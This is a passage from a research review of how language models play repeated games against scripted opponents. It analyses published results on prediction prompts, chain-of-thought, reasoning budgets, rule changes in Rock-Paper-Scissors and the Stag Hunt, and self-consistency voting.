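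The change came in round 5 according to the published paper and in round 6 according to an earlier draft. Both may describe the same play. Round 5 was a Football round, which GPT-4 would have matched anyway, so its first different move would have come in round 6. Either way, GPT-4 began to act on its predictions about as soon as they became reliable. The method also helped with a partner that always chose Ballet, raising the share of matching rounds from 60% to 90%.

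The effect may be large partly because Akata and colleagues allowed GPT-4 only a one-token answer, which gave it no other chance to reason. The evidence from games against scripted opponents is also limited. The percentages are consistent with a single ten-round match per pairing, and repeating a match would have added little information because the temperature was 0.

A trial with 195 people gives broader support for the prediction step. Each participant played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-4, with or without the step. In the Battle of the Sexes, the step led to more matching choices and raised participants' scores. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it slightly increased mutual cooperation but did not measurably change participants' scores. Participants were also more likely to believe that the version with the step was human.

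The method is limited because its prompt covers only the next move. That is enough in Rock-Paper-Scissors against the last-move player, since a player who predicts each move correctly and plays the move that beats it wins every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, defection is always the best immediate reply. A player who predicted correctly but chose the best reply for each round separately would therefore defect even against classical tit-for-tat and lose the gains from mutual cooperation.

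*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents that only predict the opponent's next move and respond to it should usually fail to sustain outcomes that depend on future rewards, such as mutual cooperation. Agents that infer the opponent's whole strategy and compare plans for later rounds should succeed. This may partly explain why Riemer and colleagues got uneven results when they gave models a prediction before each move, though their models often missed even the best immediate reply.

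### Older evidence on plain, step-by-step and tree-search prompts

*GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting methods across ten games, including Tic-Tac-Toe, simplified poker, negotiation and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It tested plain prompts, chain-of-thought prompts, majority voting and a tree-of-thought prompt, which had the model generate and evaluate several candidate answers before choosing one.

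Their measure is the player's score minus the opponent's, divided by the sum of the two. It runs from −1 to 1. In a game without draws, a player with 28 wins in 50 matches has a value of (28 − 22) / 50 = 0.12. The next table gives averages against another model that used the plain prompt.

| Model | Opponent | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.13 | 0.13 |
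| Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| CodeLlama 34B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| CodeLlama 34B | GPT-4 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 | −0.10 | −0.23 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompts help strong models, while weaker ones make more mistakes with them. The harm to weaker models is more convincing than the benefit to strong ones. With 50 matches in each of ten games, luck alone would typically move an average by about 0.04, which is more than any of the gains. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 0.02 with the original chain-of-thought prompt, but when they tried five other wordings, it did worse with all five than with the plain prompt.

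Tree-of-thought prompting did not make the models play well either. Against an opponent that moved at random, only one small model, Mistral 7B Orca, improved substantially, and it did so with chain-of-thought. In Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect-4, Breakthrough and Nim, the models lost almost every match to a search program, regardless of the prompt.

In a review of 157 of GPT-4's turns with chain-of-thought, the most common error, at 45%, was making a sensible plan and then choosing a move that did not carry it out. In the board game Breakthrough, for example, GPT-4 planned to block an attack from the front and then moved pieces at the back. This suggests one reason chain-of-thought may not help much, since a better plan is of little use if the model does not follow it.

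These results are limited evidence of how models play against scripted opponents with a fixed pattern. The only such opponent was tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the table averages the results of that game with those of nine others. The models date from 2023 and early 2024.

### Prompts for models that reason by default

Models trained to reason already do most of what a chain-of-thought prompt asks for. Das and Dube told their 14-billion-parameter model the payoffs and what had happened in earlier rounds, but not which game it was playing or what kind of opponent it faced. Most of its reasoning still had the same three parts: reviewing past rounds, forming and checking a hypothesis about the opponent, and calculating expected payoffs.

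The problem was how the model divided its reasoning. Against opponents that always cooperated or always defected, it spent about 31% of its reasoning on identifying them. Against more ambiguous opponents, that share fell by half, while rereading the history and backtracking took up 46% of the reasoning in the middle of the match and 50% late in the match. A general instruction to think step by step does not address this problem. It might help to instruct the model to compare two specific hypotheses or to test the opponent with one cooperative move, but neither instruction was tested.

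DeepSeek R1 is an exception to the rule that reasoning models gain nothing from chain-of-thought prompting. In matches run by Georgousis and colleagues, the prompt raised R1's average score against the Rock-Paper-Scissors cycle player from 5.8 to 12.4, with smaller gains against the last-move and frequency players. R1 also earned fewer points per token with this prompt in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it probably wrote more, which suggests that a model that reasons by default can still stop reasoning too soon.

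The amount of reasoning is therefore worth testing. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests it with Qwen-3.8-Flash, a recent model, in a cooperative game where a team has to deal with a changing bomb. Each condition covered the same 216 episodes.

| Thinking | Success | Wrong actions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 20.4% | 97 | 75 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens | 30.6% | 109 | 41 |
| No limit | 59.7% | not stated | not stated |

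With a limited thinking budget, more teams acted in time, but they made slightly more wrong moves. Removing the limit brought the largest improvement, especially in episodes where several actions had to stay correct as the bomb changed. Success in those episodes rose from 8.3% with thinking off to 50.0% without a limit. The game has no scripted opponent to exploit, so these results are only indirect evidence about repeated matches. They suggest that the result of comparing thinking with no thinking depends heavily on how much thinking the tester allows.

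Other recent tests leave reasoning on throughout. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro and two smaller models, with reasoning enabled wherever they support it. Their opponents reason to a fixed depth. In one condition the prompt describes that depth, and in the other the model has to infer it from past moves. Comparing the two isolates the effect of having to infer the opponent's depth, but doesn't show how much reasoning helps.

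For models that reason by default, the content of the prompt probably matters more than an instruction to reason. The strongest evidence comes from Pal and colleagues, who found that a single sentence about maximizing points made several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, defect almost constantly. Asking a model to predict its opponent may still help if the request covers how the model's own move affects later rounds, but none of these studies compares such a request with a plain prompt in a current reasoning model.

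## Why some models lose almost every round when the rules are changed

A Rock-Paper-Scissors player who moves at random loses only a third of the rounds, so a player who loses all 24 is probably following a pattern that consistently loses to the script's moves. Mistral Large lost every round when Georgousis and colleagues reversed which move beats which and tripled one of the payoffs. With a zero-shot prompt and self-consistency voting, it scored −40, the lowest possible total, in both of its matches against the cycle player. Under the ordinary rules, with the same prompt and opponent, it had won every round of both matches.

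### The changed versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors

All three changed versions keep the names Rock, Paper and Scissors. The prompt states which move beats which and for how many points, so a model does not have to discover the new rules.

| Version | Rock against Paper | Paper against Scissors | Scissors against Rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Paper wins 1 | Scissors wins 1 | Rock wins 1 |
| Reversed | Rock wins 1 | Paper wins 1 | Scissors wins 1 |
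| Tripled | Paper wins 3 | Scissors wins 1 | Rock wins 1 |
| Reversed and tripled | Rock wins 3 | Paper wins 1 | Scissors wins 1 |

Georgousis and colleagues call the reversed version a label change because swapping the names Rock and Paper in the ordinary game produces it. The reversal also flips the sign of every score, so if both players make the same moves, a player who scores 21 points under the ordinary rules scores −21 under the reversed ones.

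The tripled version has a different equilibrium. If the opponent plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities qR, qP and qS, Rock earns qS − 3qP on average, Paper earns 3qR − qS and Scissors earns qP − qR. All three are zero when qR and qP are equal and qS is three times as large, so the equilibrium strategy is to play Rock and Paper a fifth of the time each and Scissors three fifths of the time. Georgousis and colleagues treat a shift toward "higher-reward actions" as a sign that a model has adapted, but the equilibrium favors Scissors, which the tripled payoff does not involve.

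The new equilibrium also matters little against a predictable script. Paper still beats Rock in the tripled version, so the best response to each predicted move stays the same. A model that never noticed the new payoff would do just as well against the cycle player.

### Who adapts to the new rules

The next table gives average totals over five matches against the cycle player. With the tripled payoff, a realistic best total is 35, which comes from playing seven full cycles at 5 points each (3 + 1 + 1) after three rounds of watching.

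| Model | Ordinary, zero-shot | Reversed, zero-shot | Reversed, chain-of-thought | Tripled, zero-shot | Both changes, zero-shot | Both changes, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 6.0 | −4.4 | −9.0 | −4.0 | −8.6 | −8.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.6 | −12.4 | 18.4 | 35.0 | −13.4 | 33.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 19.6 | 2.2 | 8.8 | 28.0 | −8.6 | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.2 | −2.6 | 15.8 | 34.4 | 7.4 | 35.4 |
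| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 19.2 | −7.2 | 12.8 | 30.6 | −16.2 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8 | −7.4 | −4.0 | 13.8 | −12.6 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8 | −7.4 | −8.2 | 15.2 | −16.2 | −8.8 |
| Mistral Large | 20.8 | −12.4 | −6.2 | 34.8 | −11.6 | −14.6 |
| Average | 14.8 | −6.5 | 3.6 | 23.5 | −10.0 | 7.2 |
| Realistic best | 21 | 21 | 21 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Reversing the rules lowers the zero-shot average by about 21 points, from well above zero to well below it. A model that just could not follow the new rules should score about zero, like a random player. Seven of the eight averages are negative, which suggests that many of the models' moves still suited the old rules.

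Chain-of-thought prompting raises the average under the reversal by 10 points, which is too much to be luck, but nearly all of the gain comes from four of the eight variants. The two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two of Claude Sonnet 4 rise from an average of −5.0 to 14.0, while the other four rise from −7.9 to −6.9. With both changes, the gap is wider. The same four Claude variants rise from −7.7 to 24.3, and the others from −12.3 to −9.9. Built-in thinking did not prevent Claude's low scores under the reversal, although it helped about as much as the chain-of-thought prompt under the ordinary rules. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking averaged −7.2 with the zero-shot prompt and scored well only when the prompt told it to reason.

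Against the cycle player, changed labels are more disruptive than changed payoffs, although Georgousis and colleagues conclude the reverse for this game. Tripling the payoff barely lowered the zero-shot average, from 70% of the realistic best under the ordinary rules to 67%.

Any explanation of the heavy losses also has to account for why they occur only against the cycle player. Under the reversed rules, the zero-shot average falls from 10.0 to 5.9 against the last-move player and from 8.6 to 6.5 against the frequency player, but both averages remain positive.

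### A familiar counter or a fixed cycle?

A model could lose this way by correctly predicting the script's move and then playing the move that would beat it under the ordinary rules. For example, it expects Rock and plays Paper, but Rock now wins. This would be a special case of the gap between predicting an opponent's move and choosing the right response, in which the wrong response is one the model has learned well.

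Research on other tasks makes this plausible. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) gave language models familiar tasks with altered rules, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10, in *Reasoning or Reciting?* The models usually did worse than on the familiar versions, though often still better than chance. Wu and colleagues also checked separately whether the models understood the altered rule. Georgousis and colleagues report no such check, so a model in their matches may have misread the rules, or read them correctly but failed to apply them. Even for simpler question-and-answer tasks, it remains unclear which factors hurt performance most, according to *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

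Alternatively, the model may play a fixed cycle of its own, from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back, without predicting the script's moves. This cycle happens to follow the same order as the script's. Mistral Large's results under the ordinary rules suggested such a habit. If the script opens with Rock and the model with Paper, the same moves that win all 24 rounds under the ordinary rules lose all 24 under the reversed ones.

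The two explanations predict slightly different totals. A player who uses familiar counters has to see the pattern first, so its first three rounds cancel out on average. It then loses the other 21, for a total of about −21, or −35 with the tripled payoff. A player with a fixed cycle can lose from the first round, for a total of −24, or −40 with the tripled payoff.

Each pairing played only two matches with voting, so the exact total for each match can be calculated from the published average and standard deviation. The two totals differ by the standard deviation times the square root of 2. The next table compares each explanation with the model that fits it best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a chain-of-thought prompt with voting, and Mistral Large used a zero-shot prompt with voting.

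| Rules | Familiar counters predict | Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored | Fixed cycle predicts | Mistral Large scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 21 | 21 and 0 | 24 | 24 and 24 |
| Tripled | about 35 | 35 and −3 | 40 | 35 and 6 |
| Reversed | about −21 | −21 and −20 | −24 | −24 and 1 |
| Both changes | about −35 | −35 and −6 | −40 | −40 and −40 |

In one row of results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches the total expected from playing the familiar counters at least once under each set of rules. This is suggestive, but the model's other rows fit this pattern less closely. For example, with a zero-shot prompt and voting, it scored −10 and −14 under the reversed rules.

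For Mistral Large, the first few rounds support the fixed-cycle explanation. The model won round 1 in both ordinary matches and lost it in both matches with both changes, before it had seen any of the script's moves. A player guessing blindly for three rounds would have a 1 in 27 chance of losing all three, and a 1 in 729 chance of doing so in two matches in a row. But the totals alone cannot rule out that the model always opens with Paper, assumes as soon as it sees Rock that Paper and Scissors will follow, and plays the familiar counters, which would also make it lose every round.

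(All of this assumes that the script uses each move equally often. Otherwise, −40 need not mean 24 losses. The assumption fits the scores well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, using a zero-shot prompt and voting, scored exactly 21 in both ordinary matches and exactly 35 in both tripled ones, as a player should who learns an evenly balanced three-move cycle in three rounds. Georgousis and colleagues have published their code, which would confirm the sequence and its starting point.)

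Llama 3.3 also lost this way. Across the two reversed versions, Mistral Large used voting in 12 matches against the cycle player and lost every round in six of them. Llama 3.3 lost every round in four of its 12. It was also the other model whose results under the ordinary rules looked like a fixed cycle.

### The last-move player as a second test

Neither explanation predicts the results against the last-move player well. Under the reversed rules, this script answers Rock with Scissors. A model that predicted Scissors and used the familiar counter would play Rock again and keep losing for the rest of the match. No model came close to losing that consistently, and the eight zero-shot averages range from 3.2 to 12.0. Familiar counters can therefore explain the losses to the cycle player only if the models did not predict the last-move player. That is possible, since this script was also hard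 to predict in Riemer and colleagues' tests.

Once the rules are reversed, a model that plays a fixed cycle should beat the last-move player in every round from the second onward. After the model plays Rock, the script plays Scissors, and the model's next move, Paper, beats Scissors under the reversed rules. The same happens after Paper and after Scissors. The next table compares this prediction with Mistral Large's totals, again with a zero-shot prompt and voting.

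| Rules | Fixed cycle predicts | Mistral Large scored |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Tripled | about 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Reversed | 22 to 24 | 12 and 6 |
| Both changes | 36 to 40 | 19 and −2 |

The first two rows fit closely, but the last two do not. A player who never repeats a move but otherwise switches at random would average 11.5 in the reversed game, so Mistral Large may have been switching moves in no fixed order. The explanation that the model plays a rigid cycle against everyone is therefore wrong. The model may keep to the cycle in some matches and drop it in others, but this explanation was adjusted after the scores were seen.

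### The same habit in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Mistral Large's play in the Prisoner's Dilemma is better evidence that it follows fixed sequences of moves. In the version with new names and the old payoffs, it cooperated in about half the rounds against each of the four scripts. With a zero-shot prompt and voting, it scored 24 in both matches against the constant defector and 56 in both against the cycle player.

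A model that alternates between cooperating and defecting, starting with cooperation, gets both totals. Against the constant defector, it earns 1 and 2 points in turn, for 24 over 16 rounds. The cycle player also alternates but starts by defecting, so the two always make opposite moves. The model then earns 1 and 6 points in turn, for 56. A model that cooperates in eight rounds can reach 56 only if the script defects in all eight. Copying the script's last move would also earn 56 against the cycle player, but it would earn 31 against the constant defector, not 24.

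The same sequence earns less under the payoffs of the Stag Hunt, where defecting on a cooperator earns 4 instead of 6. Against the cycle player, the model then alternates between earning 1 and 4, for a total of 40 over the match. As in Rock-Paper-Scissors, a sequence that did tolerably well under the old rules gets the lowest possible total under the new ones. Mistral Large scored exactly 40 in both matches with the same prompt.

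These are inferences from published totals. Round-by-round logs would settle much of the question, since they would show whether Mistral Large opens with Paper each time and whether it keeps the same order when the script does something else. If the logs are not enough, two small changes to the cycle player would separate the explanations in the reversed game:

- **Start the script's cycle at a random point.** A model with a fixed cycle would then win every round, tie every round or lose every round, depending on the start. A model that uses familiar counters would still score about −21 each time.
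- **Run the script's cycle backward.** A fixed cycle would win one round in three, tie one and lose one, for a total of zero. Familiar counters would again lose about 21 points.

Testers could also ask the model to predict the script's next move before choosing its own. If its predictions were accurate but its moves still lost, that would suggest it was choosing the counters that win under the usual rules, at least when it could see its prediction while choosing.

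### The Prisoner's Dilemma with Stag Hunt names and payoffs

The Stag Hunt describes two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the payoffs that Georgousis and colleagues use, two cooperators get 6 points each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 1. With p for the probability that the player cooperates and q for the probability that the opponent does, the expected payoff in a round is

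2 − p + 2q + 3pq.

Each unit increase in p changes the player's expected payoff by 3q − 1, so cooperation is the better move if the opponent cooperates more than a third of the time. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability one third.

One changed version of the Prisoner's Dilemma keeps the action names C and D but uses the payoffs of the Stag Hunt. Another keeps the original payoffs but renames the actions S and H, for Stag and Hare. The joint version makes both changes, so it is the most heavily altered, but it is also a familiar game, the standard Stag Hunt with its usual action names.

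The paper appears to swap the results for the names-only and joint versions, at least in its first version. The next table keeps the published captions. It gives zero-shot averages over the eight variants and the total that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored with a copy of itself.

| Caption | Equilibrium player | Cycle player | Frequency player | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 29.8 | 56.2 | 31.2 | 64 |
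| Names only | 43.6 | 48.5 | 75.0 | 96 |
| Payoffs only | 43.1 | 49.7 | 76.1 | 96 |
| Names and payoffs | 29.5 | 57.0 | 30.6 | 64 |

The row captioned "names only" closely matches the one with Stag Hunt payoffs, and the "names and payoffs" row closely matches the default game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total of 96 when playing a copy of itself is possible only with the Stag Hunt payoffs.

The scores against the equilibrium player also support this. No player can earn more than 32 against this script under the old payoffs, but the averages are about 43. That is consistent with a script that plays the Stag Hunt's mixed equilibrium and cooperates a third of the time. Every strategy then earns an average of 8/3 points a round, or 42.7 in a match.

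The tables for opponent comprehension, cooperation rates and points per token show the same swap, so it probably happened before Georgousis and colleagues made the tables. The Rock-Paper-Scissors results do not have this problem, because a total of −40 is impossible without the tripled payoff. Georgousis and colleagues have since revised the paper and may have corrected the captions.

### Which conclusions the swap affects

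Georgousis and colleagues write that new names alone can slow a model's adaptation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, citing late comprehension rounds against the equilibrium player. Those late rounds appear to come from the joint version, where that player cooperates at random, so a model has no pattern to find. With the captions exchanged, new names made almost no difference against scripts. The main exception is Mistral Large playing against copies of itself, where its average fell from 61.4 to 52.6.

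They write that models fall back on ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma play when names and payoffs change together, and that this joint version makes weaker models more brittle. But with the captions exchanged, the joint results look much like the payoffs-only results, and some models even cooperated more. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking averaged 68.0 with its copy when only the payoffs changed and 96.0 when the names changed as well, and Mistral Large rose from 66.2 to 96.0. The familiar names may have helped these models recognize the Stag Hunt. Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking fell from 84.4 to 71.8. With five matches each, the differences could be luck.

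The payoffs-only results do not depend on the swap, but they are weaker evidence of adaptation than they seem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 had already cooperated with their copies in every round of the ordinary game, and they made the same moves for more points when the payoffs changed. Georgousis and colleagues credit them with shifting to cooperation because they scored 96 with their copies. The clearest shift came from Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, which went from never cooperating with its copy to cooperating in about 60% of rounds, although Georgousis and colleagues describe the Claude 4 models as more cautious.

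High scores against the frequency player have a similar weakness. In the Stag Hunt, the best reply to cooperation is cooperation, so this script starts cooperating with a player who mostly cooperates. A model that just returns cooperation would do well against it without using the payoffs.

The cycle player gives a cleaner comparison, because its moves are the same in both games. In the Stag Hunt, the best strategy is no longer constant defection but matching the script, cooperating when it cooperates and defecting when it defects, which earns 8 × 6 + 8 × 2 = 64. Unlike the ordinary version, this match cannot be won by habit:

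| Behavior against the Stag Hunt cycle player | Total |
|---|---|
| Matches the script in every round | 64 |
| Always cooperates | 56 |
| Flips a coin, on average | 52 |
| Eight variants, chain-of-thought | 49.8 |
| Eight variants, zero-shot | 49.7 |
| Always defects | 48 |
| Mismatches the script in every round | 40 |

The models' average total was slightly lower than choosing by coin flip would earn, and chain-of-thought did not help. With the zero-shot prompt, they cooperated with this script in about 36% of rounds, compared with 35% under the old payoffs, so the new payoffs had no visible effect. With chain-of-thought, they cooperated in about 34% of rounds, compared with 23% under the old payoffs, so they may have taken the new payoffs into account when told to reason. However, their average total implies that they cooperated about as often when the script defected as when it cooperated.

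None of these eight variants is a current model, and the changed games are close to well-known ones. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) uses a program to generate new two-player games instead of fixed, familiar ones. Against a scripted opponent in such a game, a model would have no familiar counter to use, though the opponent's moves could still happen to line up with a fixed habit of the model's.

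## Self-consistency voting: when a majority helps and when it makes play worse

Self-consistency voting samples several answers to the same prompt and keeps the most common one, so a model plays its most likely move more often. This improves play when that move is right and worsens it when the move is wrong, so voting can bring one model close to a perfect score and another close to the worst possible score.

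Xuezhi Wang, Jason Wei and colleagues introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). Chain-of-thought prompting had relied on greedy decoding, in which the model writes one chain of reasoning and always picks the most likely next token. Self-consistency samples varied chains and chooses the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. It needs no extra training and no second model to judge the results. It beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting by a wide margin on all four models in the study.

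### How a vote changes the chance of the right move

Suppose a model has two possible moves and picks the right one with probability p each time it answers. With three votes, the right move wins if two or three of the answers pick it, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Suppose each sample independently picks the right move with probability p. Taking the majority of three samples raises the chance of the right move from 0.6 to 0.648 when p is 0.6, and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.352 when p is 0.4. The change is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. It is at most about 0.096 in either direction.

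Three votes can therefore change the score only slightly in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Always cooperating with the cycle player gives up 24 points over the match, so voting can change the expected total by at most 24 × 0.096, or about 2.3 points, unless it also changes the history the model receives in later rounds.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, Georgousis and colleagues used five votes and broke ties at random. Suppose a single answer picks the right move with probability 0.3, one wrong move with probability 0.5 and the other wrong move with probability 0.2. The right move can win the vote in two ways:

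- It gets at least three votes, with probability 0.163.
- It gets two votes and ties with another move that also gets two, with probability 0.189. It then wins half the time, which adds 0.095.

Voting lowers the chance of choosing the correct move from 0.3 to 0.258. It raises the chance of choosing the more likely wrong move from 0.5 to 0.613 and lowers the chance of choosing the other wrong move from 0.2 to 0.130.

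The effect on the score depends on which wrong move loses the round and which ties. If the more likely wrong move loses and the other ties, voting lowers the expected score from −0.20 to −0.35 a round. If the more likely wrong move ties and the other loses, voting raises the expected score slightly, from 0.10 to 0.13, even though the model plays the winning move less often.

The spread of the wrong answers also matters. The next table shows the effect of five votes on a model that is right 40% of the time.

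| Wrong answers | Right with one answer | Right with five votes |
|---|---|---|
| All different from each other | 40% | 71% |
| Split evenly between two options | 40% | 45% |
| All the same | 40% | 32% |

The first row resembles a math problem with a numerical answer, where mistakes can lead to many different numbers. Rock-Paper-Scissors has only two wrong moves in any round and the Prisoner's Dilemma has one, so wrong answers are much more likely to match. Voting should therefore correct fewer errors in these games than in the tasks that made it popular.

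Voting should matter more when the model reasons before it answers. If the model names its move immediately, a large vote finds its most likely answer, which one call at temperature 0 would also give. If it reasons first, different samples can follow different arguments, and the vote combines their conclusions.

### Voting makes play less random

Voting also makes a model's moves easier to predict. This can do a lot of harm against a script that reacts to those moves, but it does none against the cycle player, which ignores them.

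GPT-4o mini chose Rock 77% of the time in Vidler and Walsh's single-round tests. With five votes, a player with the same habits would choose Rock 94% of the time, and its expected loss to the last-move player over 24 rounds would grow from about 10 points to about 19.

Less randomness can also help against the same script, because a player who has found the winning order of Rock, Scissors and Paper loses points whenever it randomly departs from that order. Whether voting helps depends on which pattern it makes more regular.

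The formulas above cover one round with a given history. In a match, the move that wins the vote becomes part of the history, which is included in the prompt for every sample in the next round. A model that tends to continue patterns in the history could settle into one early and stay in it, so voting may affect a match more than the formulas suggest.

### Average scores under the normal rules

Georgousis and colleagues added voting to all three of their prompts. The next table gives averages over the eight model variants, calculated from the published totals. Each average without voting covers 40 matches, and each with voting covers only 16, two per variant.

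| Game and opponent | Zero-shot | With voting | Chain-of-thought | With voting | Persona | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-Paper-Scissors, cycle player | 14.8 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 15.6 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors, last-move player | 10.0 | 9.6 | 14.9 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors, frequency player | 8.6 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors, equilibrium player | 0.0 | −1.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
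| Prisoner's Dilemma, cycle player | 56.2 | 56.1 | 59.2 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, constant defector | 29.8 | 29.9 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 29.6 |

Voting cannot change the expected score against the equilibrium player, yet the average scores against it still change by 0.7 to 1.7 points. The gain of about 1 point against the Rock-Paper-Scissors cycle player is within that range, so it could easily be luck.

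The gain against the last-move player with a chain-of-thought prompt is more convincing. Voting raises the average by 4.6 points, and all eight variants score higher with it. If voting had no effect, the chance of all eight rising would be about 1 in 256. The increases range from 1.5 points for Mistral Large to 8.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, whose average of 23.0 is about the highest possible. This was one of many comparisons, so some caution is still needed, but the result fits the idea that voting works best when it combines several chains of reasoning.

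### Zero-shot play against the last-move player

With the zero-shot prompt, the average against the last-move player barely changes because large gains and losses cancel out.

| Model | One answer | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 16.6 | 21.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 17.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.2 | 18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 15.0 | 22.0 |
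| DeepSeek R1 | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large | 0.8 | 0.0 |

With voting, four variants score at or near zero. Together they played eight matches, and the published averages and standard deviations imply that seven ended at exactly zero. Random play would produce a zero only about one time in ten. These models had probably settled into going from Rock to Paper to Scissors, which ties with this script. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large already seemed to have this habit without voting.

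The idea that voting only strengthens what a model usually does fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking less well. Its five matches without voting averaged 17.6 with a standard deviation of 4.0, so none of them can have scored below 10. Voting should therefore have kept it winning, but it scored 0 and 2. It also wasn't playing a rigid cycle against everyone, since it scored 21 in both matches against the cycle player with the same prompt. A few tied rounds at the start may have set a pattern in the history that the majority then kept continuing, but with only two matches, this is a guess.

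### Opposite effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Voting also affected models differently against the Prisoner's Dilemma cycle player, although the average did not change. With the zero-shot prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking and DeepSeek R1 already defected in nearly every round. Voting removed their occasional cooperation, and both scored the maximum of 64 in each match.

With voting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average instead fell from 54.2 to 52.0, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 54.8 to 52.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking fell from 52.8 to 52.0, and Llama 3.3 stayed at exactly 52.

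These models were not playing at random, although a coin-flip player also averages 52 against this script. Llama 3.3 scored exactly 52 in all five matches without voting and both matches with it, while a coin-flip player's totals would vary by about 3 points from match to match. A total of 52 with cooperation in half the rounds means that the model cooperated four times when the script cooperated and four times when the script defected. The models seem to have repeated a fixed pattern that happens to score as low as random play does on average.

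Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking had both outcomes. It averaged 58.0 over two matches with a standard deviation of 8.5, so it must have scored 52 in one and 64 in the other. Voting made its play regular within each match, but the pattern differed between the two.

### Two matches are too few

Georgousis and colleagues ran only two matches per pairing with voting because they expected the outcomes to be similar. They also conclude that voting generally reduces the variation between matches, and it often does. Against the Rock-Paper-Scissors cycle player with the zero-shot prompt, for example, four of the eight variants scored the same total in both matches.

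The others varied so much that the typical spread hardly changed. Pooled over all eight variants, the standard deviation against this script was 8.4 points without voting and 8.2 with it. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it rose from 7.2 without voting to 8.2 with it. Mistral Large scored 24 and −1 in its two chain-of-thought matches with voting.

Voting reduces randomness within a round, but two matches can still go differently. If a model is evenly split between two moves early on, the vote can go either way, and the rest of the match may depend on the result. Testing a model with voting therefore takes about as many matches as testing it without. Each model's voted score in this study comes from only two matches, so a single model's score is weak evidence.

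### Reversed rules push scores further apart

In the reversed version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, each move beats the one it normally loses to. This is a harder test for voting because many models' most likely moves are wrong. The next table gives scores against the cycle player with the chain-of-thought prompt. The last two columns come from the version that also triples one payoff.

| Model | Reversed, one answer | Reversed, five votes | Both changes, one answer | Both changes, five votes |
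|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | −9.0 | −20.5 | −8.8 | −20.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.4 | 18.5 | 33.4 | 31.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 8.8 | 14.0 | 18.4 | 35.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.8 | 20.0 | 35.4 | 36.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 12.8 | 22.5 | 9.8 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −4.0 | −0.5 | −7.2 | −27.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −8.2 | −14.0 | −8.8 | −4.5 |
| Mistral Large | −6.2 | −14.5 | −14.6 | −16.0 |
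| Average | 3.6 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 3.9 |

Under the reversed rules, voting hardly changes the average score, but six of the eight scores move further from zero. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking rises from 12.8 to 22.5, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from −9.0 to −20.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score doesn't change, and DeepSeek R1's moves toward zero. No model switches between winning and losing. The persona prompt gives a similar result, with six of the eight scores further from zero and none changing sign.

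The vote alone may not explain the size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop. Suppose each single answer had a 20% chance of winning, a 22.5% chance of tying and a 57.5% chance of losing, which gives an average score of −9 over 24 rounds. Voting over five answers would lower that to about −15. The rest of the drop could be luck, or the model could have continued a losing pattern from earlier rounds.

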